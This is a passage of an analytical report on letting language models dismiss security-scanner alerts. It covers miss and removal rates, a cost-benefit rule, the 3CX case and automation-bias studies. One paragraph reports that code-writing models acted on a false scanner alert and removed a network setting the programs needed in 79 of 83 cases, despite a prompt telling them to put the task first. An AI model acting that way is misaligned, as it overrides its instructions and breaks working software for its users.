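The labels are fairly good, but some may be wrong. Five people with experience in software engineering and security labelled the cases, spending about 30 minutes on each. After the first 15 cases, a second person reviewed every label. The reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the initial labels.

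Barsch and colleagues tested newer models on 54 cases, mostly in C and C++. In 18 cases, an attacker could exploit a library flaw through the application, and in another 18 the flaw was present but harmless. The removal rates below exclude the remaining 18, which had no known vulnerability, because a dependency scanner would not normally raise an alert about them. If a model answered "potentially affected", the alert counts as kept.

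| Model working alone | Miss rate | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 42.6% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.3% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 64.8% | 87.0% |

The larger models did not miss fewer exploitable cases. Claude Opus 5.5 missed nearly half of them, while the much cheaper Haiku missed 30%. The Opus 5.5 result is not comparable with Opus 4.6's 12% miss rate in *VEX-Bench*, because the cases, languages and instructions were different. Some of the flaws were famous, such as Heartbleed in OpenSSL, so the models may have remembered the answers. If they did, their miss rates on unfamiliar vulnerabilities would be even higher.

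Dismissing doubtful alerts can improve a model's accuracy score, but it can never lower the miss rate and may raise it. When Barsch and colleagues counted "potentially affected" answers as "not affected", every model working alone scored higher on balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on affected and unaffected cases. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 55.6% to 71.8%.

Barsch and colleagues also added a second model as a judge, which checked the first model's claims against a log of the files and web pages that model had opened. The first model then tried again with the judge's comments. With GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, Qwen's miss rate fell from 42.6% to 20.4%, and a panel of four judges did equally well. Claude Opus 5.5's miss rate fell to 27.1% with Luna as judge but did not improve when it judged its own work.

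However, the judges could not open the source code. In the nine assessments where the agent had read a repaired version of the library, the judges accepted the wrong verdict in all 28 of their reports.

Giving a model the library's source code may also help, but it costs more. Barsch and colleagues ran the *VEX-Bench* procedure, which does not supply that code, on their own cases. Qwen missed 59.3% of the exploitable cases, compared with 42.6% when it also had the code. The approach that included the code used about 80 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

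Neither test covers npm, although it is one of the largest package systems and the one where GitHub already dismisses some alerts automatically.

### NVIDIA's and Red Hat's container agents

Containers bundle an application with the packages it needs, so scanning one container can raise a long list of alerts. ZeMicheal and colleagues built an agent that turns each advisory into a checklist. For a flaw in NumPy versions before 1.19, the first item was to check the container's NumPy version, which was 1.22.2, so the agent answered that the container was not vulnerable.

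ZeMicheal and colleagues compared the agent with human analysts on 35 vulnerabilities. It agreed with the analysts on whether a vulnerability was exploitable 75.7% of the time, but on the exact justification only 54.0%. When the agent called something vulnerable, it was right 92.9% of the time. The researchers present this figure as a way to prioritise alerts, which is reasonable, but it does not measure how many real vulnerabilities the agent dismissed.

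The percentages are consistent with 37 verdicts, two more than the stated number of vulnerabilities, and nine errors. Seven or eight of those errors must have been wrong dismissals, which gives a rough miss rate of 21% or 38%. This is a poor guide to current systems because the agent used Llama 3, a model from 2024, and the analysts often disagreed among themselves.

NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security* describes the current version, which has four agents. One researches the vulnerability, and another examines the container's files. The third uses fixed rules to check versions and distributors' fixes, and asks a language model to trace the code only if the rules are inconclusive. The fourth writes the VEX statement and records the status as "unknown" if an analysis is incomplete, which is safer than treating the lack of a finding as a reason to dismiss the alert.

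The system also has a "relaxed" mode that leans towards "not reachable" or "requires configuration" when the alternative is "vulnerable". This mode would probably dismiss more false alerts, but also more real ones. NVIDIA gives no miss rate for either mode and tells users to have a security analyst check all output.

Red Hat, which sells enterprise open-source software, offers a related agent called exploit intelligence, which it says combines NVIDIA's tools with Red Hat's own software for tracing function calls. If the agent classifies an alert as a false positive, it automatically writes a VEX file, which another Red Hat product reads to silence the alert. Red Hat does not mention a human approving the file before the alert is silenced.

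Red Hat says the agent can "definitively determine" whether a vulnerable function is reachable, but publishes no miss rate to support that. Several of its staff helped build *VEX-Bench*, on which no agent came close to giving definitive answers. *VEX-Bench* tested general coding agents, however, so Red Hat's product could do better or worse.

### What Dependabot dismisses by rule

GitHub's *About Dependabot auto-triage rules* describes written rules that dismiss or snooze alerts about dependencies. The rules run before GitHub sends notifications, so developers may never learn about an alert that a rule has dismissed.

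GitHub has a built-in rule that dismisses low-impact alerts in npm projects. It applies when a project uses the vulnerable package only for development and the vulnerability is one of certain types that are unlikely to do much harm there, such as one that could slow down a build. The rule does not read the application's code. GitHub enables it by default in public repositories, and administrators can switch it off.

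Teams can also write their own rules. InfoQ (2023) reported when GitHub introduced them that a custom rule can dismiss an alert indefinitely or snooze it until a patch is available. Snoozing makes sense when nobody can fix the problem yet, but the application may be exposed in the meantime.

GitHub reopens an automatically dismissed alert if the alert no longer meets the rule's conditions, whether because the package is now used in production or because GitHub has revised the advisory.

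The rule's main advantage over a model is predictability. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read its conditions. It can still be wrong if a project labels its packages incorrectly. Many web projects combine all their packages into one file for the browser, and that file can include packages the manifest lists as development-only. The rule could then hide a flaw in code that reaches every visitor.

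### How a code change makes a correct verdict wrong

Suppose an application uses Pillow, a Python image library, only to open pictures and make thumbnails. A scanner reports a flaw in `ImageMath.eval`, a Pillow function that calculates a new image from a formula. The application never calls this function, so a model correctly labels the flaw "not reachable" and the team dismisses the alert.

Six months later, a developer adds a feature that lets users blend pictures with their own formulas, which it evaluates with `ImageMath.eval`. The vulnerable code is now reachable, and attackers control its input. But neither Pillow's version nor the advisory has changed, so a scanner that compares the two finds nothing new, and the alert stays closed.

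Even less noticeable changes can make a dismissal wrong. In Sublist3r, the main function runs every search-engine class in a list, so adding a class to that list can make a large amount of code reachable. An update to one library can make it start calling a vulnerable function in another. In the MongoDB example, an administrator could reverse the verdict by editing one setting, without changing any code. DevGuard warns that if someone later removes a mitigation, the justification based on it silently becomes false.

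Verdicts on the first two questions are easier to keep up to date. If a developer adds a missing package or returns to a vulnerable version, the manifest or lock file normally changes, and the scanner checks it against the advisories again. A "not reachable" verdict depends on every call in the program, so confirming that it still holds requires repeating the analysis. At GPT-5.5's average cost of $1.08 per case in *VEX-Bench*, rechecking 200 dismissed alerts would cost about $216 each time.

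## What a wrong dismissal costs compared with a needless review

A needless review takes someone about ten minutes. A wrong dismissal usually does no harm, because attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, but occasionally it leads to a breach that costs millions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of systems that filter alerts about attacks on running computers, calls the damage from a suppressed real alert "unbounded". Taken literally, that would rule out dismissing any alert, since no amount of saved time could outweigh an unlimited loss. A team that wants to dismiss some of its alerts therefore has to estimate the loss, at least roughly.

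### When dismissing an alert pays

Suppose that a model has called an alert a false positive, and the team can either close it or pay someone to check. The choice depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the alert is real despite the model's verdict
- *h*, the chance that a human reviewer would miss it too
- *L*, the expected loss from leaving the vulnerability in the code
- *C*, the cost of the review

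The review costs *C* whatever it finds. It prevents a loss only if the alert is real and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *h*), so on average it is worth *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. Dismissal therefore pays only when

*p*(1 − *h*)*L* < *C*

The expected loss *L* is the chance that attackers exploit the flaw multiplied by the damage if they do. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $2 million in damage gives an *L* of $2,000. The chance should cover the whole time the flaw would stay in the code, which can be years if the dismissal has no expiry date. Strictly, the team should subtract the repair cost from *L*, because it must pay for the repair if the review finds the flaw.

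Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a similar rule for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. An analyst should investigate an alert if the probability of an attack is at least *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a missed attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir assume a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Their rule assigns no cost to investigating a real attack, but it gives nearly the same answer as the rule above when *p* is small.

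At those costs, an analyst should investigate an alert even if it is 90% likely to be harmless. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safeguard, which is to investigate any alert with a 45% to 55% probability of being real. But those alerts are already far above the 9.1% threshold, so the safeguard never changes a decision. The hardest alerts to decide are those near 9%, which most people would call probably false.

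### How likely a dismissed alert is to be real

For a dismissed alert, *p* is the wrong-dismissal share. Bayes' rule gives it from the base rate *b*, the miss rate *m* and the removal rate *r*, by dividing the real alerts that the model dismisses by everything it dismisses:

*p* = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*r*)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses the same rule to explain why attack detectors perform worse than expected. When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. This makes a model that dismisses alerts look accurate, because most of its dismissals would be correct even if it were bad at recognizing attacks.

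On the OWASP Benchmark, Xiong and Zhang's agent missed 22.25% of real vulnerabilities and removed 93.7% of false positives. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 alerts were real, the agent would dismiss about 866 alerts, including 22 real ones. Its dismissals would be right 97.4% of the time, but it would still dismiss more than a fifth of the real vulnerabilities.

Now suppose that a review takes 10 minutes, that a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, and that reviewers never miss anything (*h* = 0). Each review costs $16.67, so skipping 866 of them saves 144 hours, or about $14,400. That is about $650 for each of the 22 hidden vulnerabilities. If the expected loss per vulnerability is more than $650, the team loses money by dismissing these alerts. The model's fee, about 15 cents per alert, is too small to matter.

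The break-even figure depends heavily on the type of weakness. The table keeps the base rate and removal rate fixed and changes only the miss rate.

| Miss rate used | Real alerts dismissed (of 100) | Wrong-dismissal share | Reviews needed to find one real alert | Break-even *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, 22.25% | 22 | 2.6% | 39 | about $650 |
| SQL injection, 1.10% | 1 | 0.13% | 768 | about $12,800 |
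| Weak hashing, 84.50% | about 85 | 9.1% | 11 | about $180 |

These amounts are illustrative. The miss rates come from small test programs, and the true base rate and removal rate also vary by type. But the removal rate matters much less than the miss rate. For command injection, Xiong and Zhang report a removal rate of 98.4% and a miss rate of 2.38%. These rates give a break-even of about $6,200, compared with $5,900 if the removal rate stays at 93.7%.

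A high break-even does not make dismissal safe, because the expected loss also varies by type of flaw. The agent is very good at recognising real SQL injection, but that flaw can expose an entire customer database. It is very bad at recognising weak hashing, but a weak hash may do no harm if the program only uses it to name temporary files. A team that compared only miss rates could end up automating the dismissals where a mistake would do the most harm.

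### How the base rate changes the answer

With the overall miss rate of 22.25% and all other inputs as before, the break-even falls quickly as more of the alerts are real:

| Base rate | Alerts dismissed (of 1,000) | Real alerts among them | Wrong-dismissal share | Break-even *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 930 | 2 | 0.2% | about $7,000 |
| 5% | 901 | 11 | 1.2% | about $1,350 |
| 10% | 866 | 22 | 2.6% | about $650 |
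| 25% | 758 | 56 | 7.3% | about $230 |
| 50% | 580 | 111 | 19.2% | about $90 |

When real alerts are rare, halving their share of all alerts roughly doubles the break-even point, so a noisy scanner is the best candidate for automated dismissal. A team should therefore redo the calculation whenever it improves its scanner. If better rules raise the share of real alerts from 10% to 25%, each dismissal becomes almost three times as likely to be wrong, even with the same model.

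### Putting a figure on the expected loss

The cost of a breach is the easier half of *L* to find. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 and puts the average at $4.99 million, or $6.3 million in financial services. If a vulnerability would lead to an average breach, a 1-in-7,700 chance of exploitation is enough for the expected loss to reach the $650 break-even. The required chance is 1 in 390 for SQL injection and 1 in 27,000 for weak hashing.

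That average is too high for many flaws. IBM's figure is per breach, not per vulnerability, and a flaw in a small internal tool may expose very little. If the damage were $50,000, the chance of exploitation would have to be 1 in 77 for the expected loss to reach $650.

The chance of exploitation is much harder to estimate. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software vulnerabilities, counted 495 flaws with first evidence of real attacks in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same period, but many of the 495 had been published earlier, so it is not the share of new vulnerabilities that were attacked. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has since fallen, mainly because the number of published vulnerabilities has grown faster than the number attacked. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence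 Report* has lower counts for the first half of 2026, with 239 exploited flaws against 21,667 disclosures, or 1.1%. The US government's list had only 82, according to the same report. Catalogues that differ this much are probably all missing some attacks.

These figures count a flaw as exploited if attackers used it against anyone, so they don't measure the chance that attackers will exploit it at a given company. Multiplying 1.4% by $4.99 million gives an *L* of about $70,000, more than 100 times the break-even, but this assumes that every company with an exploited flaw suffers an average breach. If only about one in 108 did, *L* would be $650 and the team would break even. The available figures do not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

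The figures also leave out most of what SAST tools find. A flaw in a company's private code normally has no CVE number, so it is in neither Garrity's count nor Flashpoint's. Attackers have to discover such a flaw themselves, which makes an attack less likely, but no outside advisory will warn the company about it.

AI could make these flaws easier for attackers to find, though the published counts show little effect on exploitation so far. Of 1,061 published vulnerabilities that Garrity traced to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. The data include only reported flaws, so an attacker who used a model to search one company's website would not appear in them.

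The evidence on timing is better. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days in early 2026, down from 120 days in 2025, and in 23% of cases the evidence came on or before the day of publication. A team that takes 80 days to notice a wrongly dismissed dependency alert is too late for about half of the flaws that attackers exploit. Exploitation has also become the most common way into an organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest annual study began with a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier.

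Because *L* is uncertain by a factor of 100 or more, the decision rule can't settle every alert, but it is still useful for the clear cases. A possible SQL injection on a public login page is almost certainly worth $16.67 of review time, and a weak hash in a script that only developers run probably isn't.

### A correct warning that people dismissed: 3CX

In 2023, people dismissed a correct warning about an attack on 3CX, a phone software company with more than 600,000 business customers. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the security product SentinelOne began detecting suspicious behaviour in the 3CX desktop app on 22 March 2023 and removed the app from some customers' computers. When customers raised this on 3CX's forum, moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told them to contact that company.

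The alerts were right. Attackers had hidden code in the app that downloaded a program for stealing system information and browser data. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported the attack on 29 March and linked it to North Korea. 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day and told customers to uninstall the app.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later explained the company's mistake in an interview that ReversingLabs quotes. The company had uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with many antivirus programs. None raised a new warning, so 3CX took SentinelOne's alert for a false positive. Many customers and the firms that manage their security made the same mistake and exempted the app from further checks. Fortinet describes some of those exemptions as "poorly scoped", meaning they covered more than they needed to.

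This case shows that *L* can include other people's losses. The supplier's dismissal left its customers exposed, and a calculation based only on the supplier's own losses would have missed most of the harm. The case also shows that people, like models, can take a missing signal for evidence of safety. It is not evidence of how often models go wrong, because the alerts came from software that watches running programs and people judged them without a language model.

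3CX learned of its mistake within about a week because outside companies were investigating the same app. A company that wrongly dismisses an alert about its own private code usually has nobody outside to correct it.

### The case for letting models dismiss alerts

The decision rule compares dismissal with a review, but many teams never review most of their alerts. That alone does not change the $650 break-even. If someone would have read only one alert in five, dismissing them all saves only a fifth of the review costs and gives up only a fifth of the protection. Leaving alerts unread does change how well the team can use its time.

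Suppose the team can review only 200 of the 1,000 alerts. If it picks them at random, it finds about 20 of the 100 vulnerabilities. If the model sorts the alerts first, it keeps about 134, of which 78 are real. The team can review all 134 and use its remaining 66 reviews on dismissed alerts, finding about 79 vulnerabilities in total. That is about four times as many as with random selection, even though the model wrongly dismisses 22 vulnerabilities. This is a strong argument for using a model when a team has a large backlog.

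People also miss vulnerabilities, and a review is worth less as their miss rate, *h*, rises. Two experienced people who labelled 50 alerts for Xiong and Zhang initially disagreed on seven. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each was wrong about 8% of the time. Using 8% for *h* raises the break-even from $650 to about $700. A 50% miss rate would double it to $1,300.

But the relevant *h* is probably higher than 8%, because it applies only to real alerts that the model has already misjudged, and those may be hard for people to judge too. For example, both the model and people misjudged the bug in the Android audio driver.

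Even a good review is wasted if nobody fixes the flaw it finds. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of Verizon's study, reports that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. If a team repaired the same share of the flaws its reviewers found, the break-even would rise to about $2,500. The sensible response is to fix more of the flaws, even though the higher break-even makes dismissal look cheaper.

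False positives do harm beyond the minutes spent reviewing each one. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that they are a main reason developers ignore or abandon scanners. According to Help Net Security's *91% noise*, they can also lead teams to ignore everything below high severity, which is a crude form of mass dismissal. If 10% of the ignored alerts are real, 10% of those dismissals are wrong, compared with 2.6% for the model in the example. A team that already ignores whole categories would probably do better to let a model sort those alerts.

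The same article gives the strongest numbers for automation, from a test by Ghost Security. The company's scan of Python projects built with the Flask web framework raised 1,166 command injection alerts, of which only six were real. Reviewing them all at $100 an hour would cost about $19,400, or over $3,200 for each vulnerability found. If a model had the same miss and removal rates for command injection as Xiong and Zhang's agent, dismissing the alerts it called false would save money unless the expected loss per missed flaw exceeded about $133,000. That figure is unreliable because the rates come from Java test programs, but even a much worse model could be worth using when 99.5% of the alerts are false.

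Help Net Security reports that AI-assisted triage saved over 350 hours across all 2,116 alerts in the test. Reviewing every alert by hand would take about that long at 10 minutes each, so the estimate seems to leave out the time analysts still spent on the alerts that the model kept, even though the article says people made the final decisions. Reviewing just the 180 real alerts would take 30 hours.

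A needless alert can also do more damage than a wasted review if it goes straight to a model that writes code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that developers who ignore a false alert leave working code alone, whereas models tend to act on it. In one test, the scanner flagged a network setting that the programs needed. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. A team with this set-up should use a higher *C* that accounts for broken software, which strengthens the case for filtering alerts before they reach the coding model.

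### Ranking alerts without closing them

The team with time for 200 reviews benefits mostly from the order in which it reads the alerts. It would find the same 79 vulnerabilities if the model put its 134 suspicious alerts at the top of the queue and left the other 866 open below them. Closing those 866 only makes the 21 vulnerabilities among them harder to find if the team later has more time or learns of an attack on a similar flaw.

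*Using machine learning approaches to classify false-positives generated by static analysis tools* (2026) recommends ranking alerts because a yes-or-no classifier will sometimes discard a real warning. It describes several older systems that estimate how likely each alert is to be real and sort the list accordingly. Researchers compare these systems by counting the real alerts near the top. One system, VULRG, found more real alerts than another, DEFP, at every cut-off tested, from the top 5% of the list to the top 60%.

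Ranking does not guarantee that a team will catch everything, because an alert in 900th place that nobody reads protects the company no better than a dismissed one. The one real advantage of closing alerts over ranking them is a shorter queue. A ranked queue of 1,000 open alerts may discourage developers as much as before, even if the first 134 are well chosen.

Under the decision rule, a team with a ranked list should keep reading until *p*(1 − *h*)*L* for the next alert falls below the cost of checking it. If *L* is $200 and reviewers miss nothing, a review is worth its cost only when the alert has at least an 8.3% chance of being real. The team should then read the 134 suspicious alerts and stop, because only 2.6% of the rest are real. If *L* is $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.8%, and the team should read all 1,000. Reviewing the 866 alerts that the model labeled false positives would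 cost $14,400 and prevent about $44,500 in expected losses.

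## Why developers accept the model's verdict

A team can have a developer confirm each alert the model dismisses, but this helps only if the developer catches the wrong dismissals. In the closest experiment so far, security analysts sorted emails that staff had reported as possible phishing. The analysts missed 17% of one set of malicious emails when they worked without AI, and 46% when an AI agent had wrongly labelled those emails "not malicious".

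No published experiment seems to have shown developers wrong "likely false positive" verdicts on SAST alerts and counted how many they accepted. The evidence below comes mostly from phishing triage, code review and medicine, so it is indirect.

### Following wrong advice and failing to look

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research on automation bias, which separates two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it.

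A "likely false positive" label can cause errors of both commission and omission. Suppose a model gives this label to the real SQL injection alert in the earlier `clean()` example. One developer reads the explanation and closes the alert without opening `clean()`, which is an error of commission. Another works only on alerts without the label and never opens this one, which is an error of omission. A better explanation could help the first developer but not the second, who never reads it.

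Clinicians have been misled by both wrong diagnoses and wrong all-clears from automated systems. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median detection rate for breast cancer fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system wrongly suggested that there was none. They also spent less time looking at those images.

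### The phishing trial

The phishing figures come from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft researcher's test of a Microsoft product. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company, and each sorted 25 real emails as malicious or not. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation.

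The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. To make a wrong "not malicious" verdict, Bono attached the explanation for a harmless email to a similar malicious one. For example, Bono paired an email impersonating Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts correct without AI | Analysts correct with the verdict |
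|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 83% | 54% |

Only the two "not malicious" rows show a statistically significant difference. The analysts often followed the agent when it called an email harmless, but they did not simply follow it when it raised an alarm. Language models treat alarms and assurances in much the same way.

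Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were more accurate overall, even though they missed more attacks. Each analyst's queue contained 20 emails that the agent had called harmless, one of which was malicious. At the rates in the table, an analyst would misjudge about seven of the 20 without AI and three with the verdicts. Nearly all the avoided mistakes were false alarms.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queue. If an analyst with the accuracy of the group without AI thought an email with that verdict looked malicious, the chance that it was malicious was still only about 11%. The scoring gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so calling an email malicious raised the expected score only if the chance was above 20%. At 11%, the analyst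 would do better to accept the agent's verdict. Under Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold of 9.1%, the analyst should overrule it. How a team rewards its reviewers may therefore matter as much as their attitude to AI.

The 29-point gap is a rough estimate. Each analyst saw only one wrong "not malicious" verdict, so the gap compares about 26 misses in one group with nine in the other. The email order also differed, since the group with verdicts saw the planted attack among the harmless emails at the end of the queue, while the group without AI saw the emails in random order. A third group had the agent's order without its verdicts, but the paper does not give that group's error rate on the planted attacks.

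Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has called harmless, because they usually agree with it. Microsoft's product closes those emails without review. But the analysts caught 54% of the wrong verdicts. If the agent recognised 80% of attacks, analysts who reviewed only the emails it flagged would catch about 70% of all attacks. Reviewing the rest as well would raise this to 81%. Whether the extra review is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

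Showing the verdict also makes each review less valuable. In the earlier decision rule, *h* is the chance that a human reviewer misses a real alert. In the trial, *h* was 17% without the verdict and 46% with it. If those rates held for code, the example's break-even would rise from $650 to about $780 for reviewers who did not see the verdict and $1,200 for those who did.

### Studies of developers

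The most closely related study of SAST alerts is *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026). In it, 24 people, ten of them software developers, judged Semgrep alerts in a Java web application using two versions of a tool in which a language model explains each alert. They classified 46% of the alerts correctly with the old version and 53% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Excluding "unsure" answers, the figures are 56% and 63%.

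The study included no wrong AI verdicts, so it cannot measure automation bias. Its results do suggest that these participants were not much better than guessing, though this estimate is rough because most finished only two or three alerts with each version. Fourteen had never used a SAST tool. Asking someone with so little experience to confirm a dismissal may add little protection, even if that person ignores the model's label.

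*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of omission errors in code review. In its experiment, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Those who started from a review written by GPT-4 kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor issues than developers working without one, but did not find more of the serious ones. Most of the planted faults made code harder to maintain and were not security flaws.

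The developers did not save time either, even when given a review that listed every planted fault, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. If confirming a model's dismissals is much faster than ordinary triage, the team should find out whether its reviewers are still checking the code.

Habits other than automation bias could also affect such reviews. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) studied how often any cognitive bias appears when people program with a language model. They watched 14 student and professional developers for an hour each and judged 48.8% of 2,013 actions to be biased. Actions involving a model were more likely to be biased than others. The most common category in those actions was "instant gratification", at 19.3%.

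These percentages are not error rates, because a biased action can still have a good result. The researchers assigned the biases by watching recordings, and the participants were doing ordinary programming, not judging security alerts. Another headline figure, 56.4%, is unclear because the abstract gives it as the share of biased actions that involved a model, while the introduction gives it as the share of model-related actions that were biased.

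### How much expertise helps

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

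*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a military experiment that compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. On easy cases, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. People's background in AI made no measurable difference.

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who had received such training and could choose whether to consult a model. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that they scored 73.3% when the model's advice was wrong in three of six cases and 84.9% when all of it was correct.

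Developers who know their code and will have to repair it may check a model's verdict more carefully than experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, but many of the nine used paid online workers with little knowledge of the task and no stake in the result. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did work resembling their own. However, the analysts in the phishing trial were professionals whose pay depended partly on accuracy, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts.

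### Correct verdicts, little time and bulk actions

Developers rarely see a wrong dismissal. At the overall rates in the earlier example, a developer would see 38 correct dismissals for every wrong one. For SQL injection, the figure would be 767, so a developer who reviewed ten dismissals a week would see a wrong one about every year and a half. If the developer accepts it, usually nothing reveals the mistake, so the model seems to have been right.

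Dratsch and colleagues used the ten correct suggestions to build this kind of trust. But all the radiologists saw them, so the experiment can't show how much the correct advice contributed to the later mistakes.

Time pressure probably makes checking worse. Participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues had 15 minutes for up to five alerts, and their median time fell from 5.1 minutes on the first alert to 1.2 minutes on the fourth. Some of the drop came from getting used to the code, and the researchers did not test whether faster decisions were less accurate. But dismissals are often hard to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

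A fluent explanation may make it easier for developers to accept a verdict without checking it. In the phishing trial, the wrong verdicts came with explanations written for other emails. These explanations sounded plausible but contained no evidence about the email in question. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency itself causes the problem, but found no study that tested this directly.

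Bulk actions can remove the check altogether. A developer who closes 50 alerts labelled "likely false positive" at once has probably read the labels but not the code. If 2.6% of such dismissals are wrong, as in the earlier example, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the 50 alerts is real.

### When developers distrust a useful tool

People can also trust a tool too little. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) had 17 professional developers at Microsoft run DeepVulGuard, an AI vulnerability detector, on their own projects. The tool raised 170 alerts in 1.7 million lines of code. Only 53% of the developers trusted its alerts, and 30% said they had lost trust after repeated false positives.

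The developers' distrust was mostly justified, since they considered only 18% of the 51 alerts they commented on to be useful and free of significant problems. Even so, 59% of the developers said they would keep using the tool.

DeepVulGuard also used GPT-4 to filter its alerts, hiding any that GPT-4 judged false. Because developers never saw the hidden alerts, a wrongly dismissed vulnerability could not reduce their trust in the tool the way a visible false alarm could. The tool found only 32% of the known Python vulnerabilities in a test set. Teams that judge a triage model by the mistakes they notice will tend to ask for fewer false alarms, which can mean more wrong dismissals.

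Some developers may accept the model's verdict knowing that it could dismiss real flaws. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites a survey at Microsoft in which developers were willing to miss some flaws in return for far fewer false alarms. The review also reports that developers engage more with findings from static application security testing (SAST) when their team includes someone responsible for security.

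Distrust can also have little to do with the quality of the work. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four vulnerabilities. After each choice, they falsely told participants that a person had written one fix and a language model the other, when language models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but those who changed their choice tended to switch to the supposedly human fix.

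Distrusting a correct verdict can do more harm when the verdict is that the alert is real, because the developer may leave the vulnerability in the code. Distrusting a correct dismissal wastes a few minutes on a review.

### When explanations help

According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. Otherwise, they can increase it.

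For BenchmarkTest00171, the program with the lookup table, a model could explain its dismissal by saying that the command uses only the value under `keyA-40534` and pointing to the line that sets this value to a fixed string. A developer can confirm that in seconds. An explanation like "The application validates this input earlier" is much harder to check, because the developer has to find every route by which the input arrives. It gives the developer a reason to accept the dismissal but little help in testing it.

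*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of displaying AI advice on simulated security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each display.

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Judgements changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 12% |
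| Short written explanation | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 19% |
| Score with an optional explanation | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 23% |

Participants decided fastest with a written explanation, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. A display that showed what would change the verdict led to better decisions but took more effort. In one example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats.

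This is only modest evidence against plain scores. Nobody in the study worked without AI, and Rajhans does not report separate results for cases where the AI's advice was wrong. A display could therefore do well because it made people more likely to follow advice that was usually right. Developers using such a display would also be more likely to accept wrong dismissals.

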